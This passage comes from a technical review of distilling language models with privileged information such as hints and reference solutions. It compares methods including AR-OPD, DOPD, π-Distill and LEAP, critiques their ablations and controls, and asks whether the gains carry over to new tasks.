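Across seven tests of maths, code, science and medicine, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.2 per cent before training. After training, it averaged 65.2 per cent with P as the target, 67.9 with T and 70.3 with AR-OPD. AR-OPD's lead over T is less secure than it looks, because its two reported maths scores match different values of λ. In a comparison of five values, the reported 74.6 per cent on MATH-500 appears only at λ = 0.8, and the reported 57.5 per cent on a smaller competition set appears only at λ = 0.6. At the default of 0.6, the MATH-500 score was 71.6 per cent, 0.6 points above the student trained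 on T.

The results also do not show that the solutions taught the student anything specific to its problems. The experiments did not include a reference-free run, though such a run would have changed little for a model teaching itself. The useful control would be to give the teacher a solution to a different problem, which produced large gains in some of the experiments described earlier.

Purified OPSD removes the boost that a token gets merely for coming next in the solution, though its gains also lack a control for the solution. AR-OPD doesn't remove this boost, because its anchor is also given half a solution and may favour that solution's wording.

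### Privilege illusion

DOPD filters by position. Yu and colleagues begin with what they call *privilege illusion*, mistaking an advantage in information for an advantage in ability. A larger teacher that also has hints has both advantages over the student, and only the advantage in ability is certain to be learnable.

To show the problem, they compared ordinary distillation from the 8B teacher with three versions that used hints. When only the teacher or only the student had the hints during training, the student was slightly ahead at first, but later its score fell and its predictions collapsed onto a few tokens. When both models had the hints, the student improved, but by less than with ordinary distillation. In all these runs, the student learned from every token in the same way.

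Yu and colleagues then looked for the tokens at which the teacher is more able rather than better informed. They give both models the hint p and compare the probabilities of the token y that the student wrote:

$$A = \left|\,\log T(y \mid x, p) - \log S(y \mid x, p)\,\right|$$

Here x is the problem, and both models also see the response so far. A is about 2.08 if the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.1, and zero if both give it 0.8. Since both models have the same information, Yu and colleagues attribute any disagreement to a difference in ability. It could also come from style, where Zhao and colleagues' teachers and students disagreed most.

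As a check, they ran ordinary distillation without the fifth of tokens where A was largest, and the student made only about half its usual gain. Leaving out a random fifth, or the fifth with the smallest A, made little difference. The high-A tokens therefore matter for training, but they may not carry ability, because tokens on which the models disagree provide most of the training signal whatever causes the disagreement.

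DOPD chooses a target for each token by comparing A with its average. In the table, the "hinted student" is the current student with the hint in its prompt.

| Size of A | Probability of the token | Student learns from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High under both models | Hinted teacher | 0.6 |
| Small | Low under both models | Hinted student | 0.3 |
| Large | Higher under the teacher | Hinted teacher | 1 |
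| Large | Higher under the student | Hinted student | 0.6 |

For tokens with the full weight, DOPD uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. For the rest, it uses reverse KL on the most likely tokens. Even at full weight, the separation is incomplete because the student learns without the hint, but its target is computed with it and so includes whatever the hint contributed.

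Across eight tests, the student's score rose from 39.1 to 51.4 per cent, close to the teacher's 52.8. Ordinary distillation reached 43.9. The scores below help separate the effect of the hints from that of the filter.

| Method | C-Eval (%) | LiveBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 65.2 | 40.9 |
| DOPD without the filter | 67.6 | 41.3 |
| DOPD without the hints | 63.6 | 38.3 |
| DOPD | 71.3 | 49.8 |

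Each part helps little on its own, but the two together help a lot. The third row isn't a clean ablation, though, because removing the hints also removes the training on some tokens. Without hints, the "hinted student" is just the student, so in two of DOPD's four cases the student learns from itself and the loss is zero. This may be why this version did worse than ordinary distillation. Yu and colleagues didn't try hints from other problems, which would remove the relevant information while keeping those parts of the loss active.

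### Using privilege against a shortcut

All these designs try to stop privileged information from creating a shortcut. Privileged information can also help remove a shortcut that is already in the data. Zapzalka and Makar train a teacher on privileged *mediating variables*, through which the input actually influences the label, so that its student will ignore spurious cues.

Suppose a student model has to diagnose heart disease from X-rays, and the mediating variable is the size of the heart. The disease affects 80 per cent of patients with large hearts and 20 per cent of the others. In the training data, a printed mark appears on 90 per cent of ill patients' films and 10 per cent of healthy patients' films, because of where the scans took place. A student trained on the diagnoses should use both clues. For a large heart, it will put the chance of illness at 97 per cent with the mark and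 31 per cent without it. At a hospital that prints no marks, it will miss many ill patients.

A teacher that sees only heart size predicts 80 per cent in both cases. If the student can measure the heart from the image, it matches this teacher best by ignoring the mark. If it can't, the mark still helps, because marked films more often show large hearts. If large and small hearts are equally common, this student's best predictions are 64 per cent with the mark and 36 per cent without. These are less extreme than the 90 and 10 per cent it would learn from the diagnoses, but they still rely on the shortcut. This use of privilege therefore also depends on whether the student can recover the information.

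To test such a student, an experimenter would change the mark and keep the image of the heart the same, much as Abbasi changed the artificial cue in network traffic. Ignoring the mark should lower the student's score on films from the original hospital, so a higher score there would be the wrong sign to look for.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

π-Distill, DOPD, and ViCuR with a larger teacher all beat a comparison without privileged information, and LEAP beat one with very little, so the privileged information probably helped. We also need tasks unlike the training ones to find out whether the student learned a method.

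π-Distill has some of the best evidence of this kind. After training on the shop tasks, the Qwen3 students took seven tests of answering questions with a search tool. They did better than the base models, whereas students trained by reinforcement learning alone did worse than the base models. Something in the privileged training therefore carried over to a different job, though it may have been a general skill with tools, or simply less damage to existing skills.

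DOPD trained students on only code or only reasoning problems and tested them on the other. They beat the next-best method by 3.1 and 4.3 points, but the other methods differed from DOPD in more than the hints. ViCuR's geometry tests changed the style of the problems but not the subject.

LEAP gives the clearest description of what a student learned. Its student learned to look first where an object is likely to be. In one game after training, it went straight to the side table and the dresser to find a watch, while its predecessor had searched the shelves one by one. Choudhury and Sodhi explain that GPT-4o also searches likely places, but its expectations come from the internet and don't quite match where objects are in ALFWorld. The student's advantage is therefore partly knowledge of where this game's objects tend to be. That knowledge counts as a mechanism in new games built the same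 way, because it still works there, but it would be a shortcut in a house with the watches in the kitchen. A test that moved the objects would show how well the student searches once its first guesses fail.
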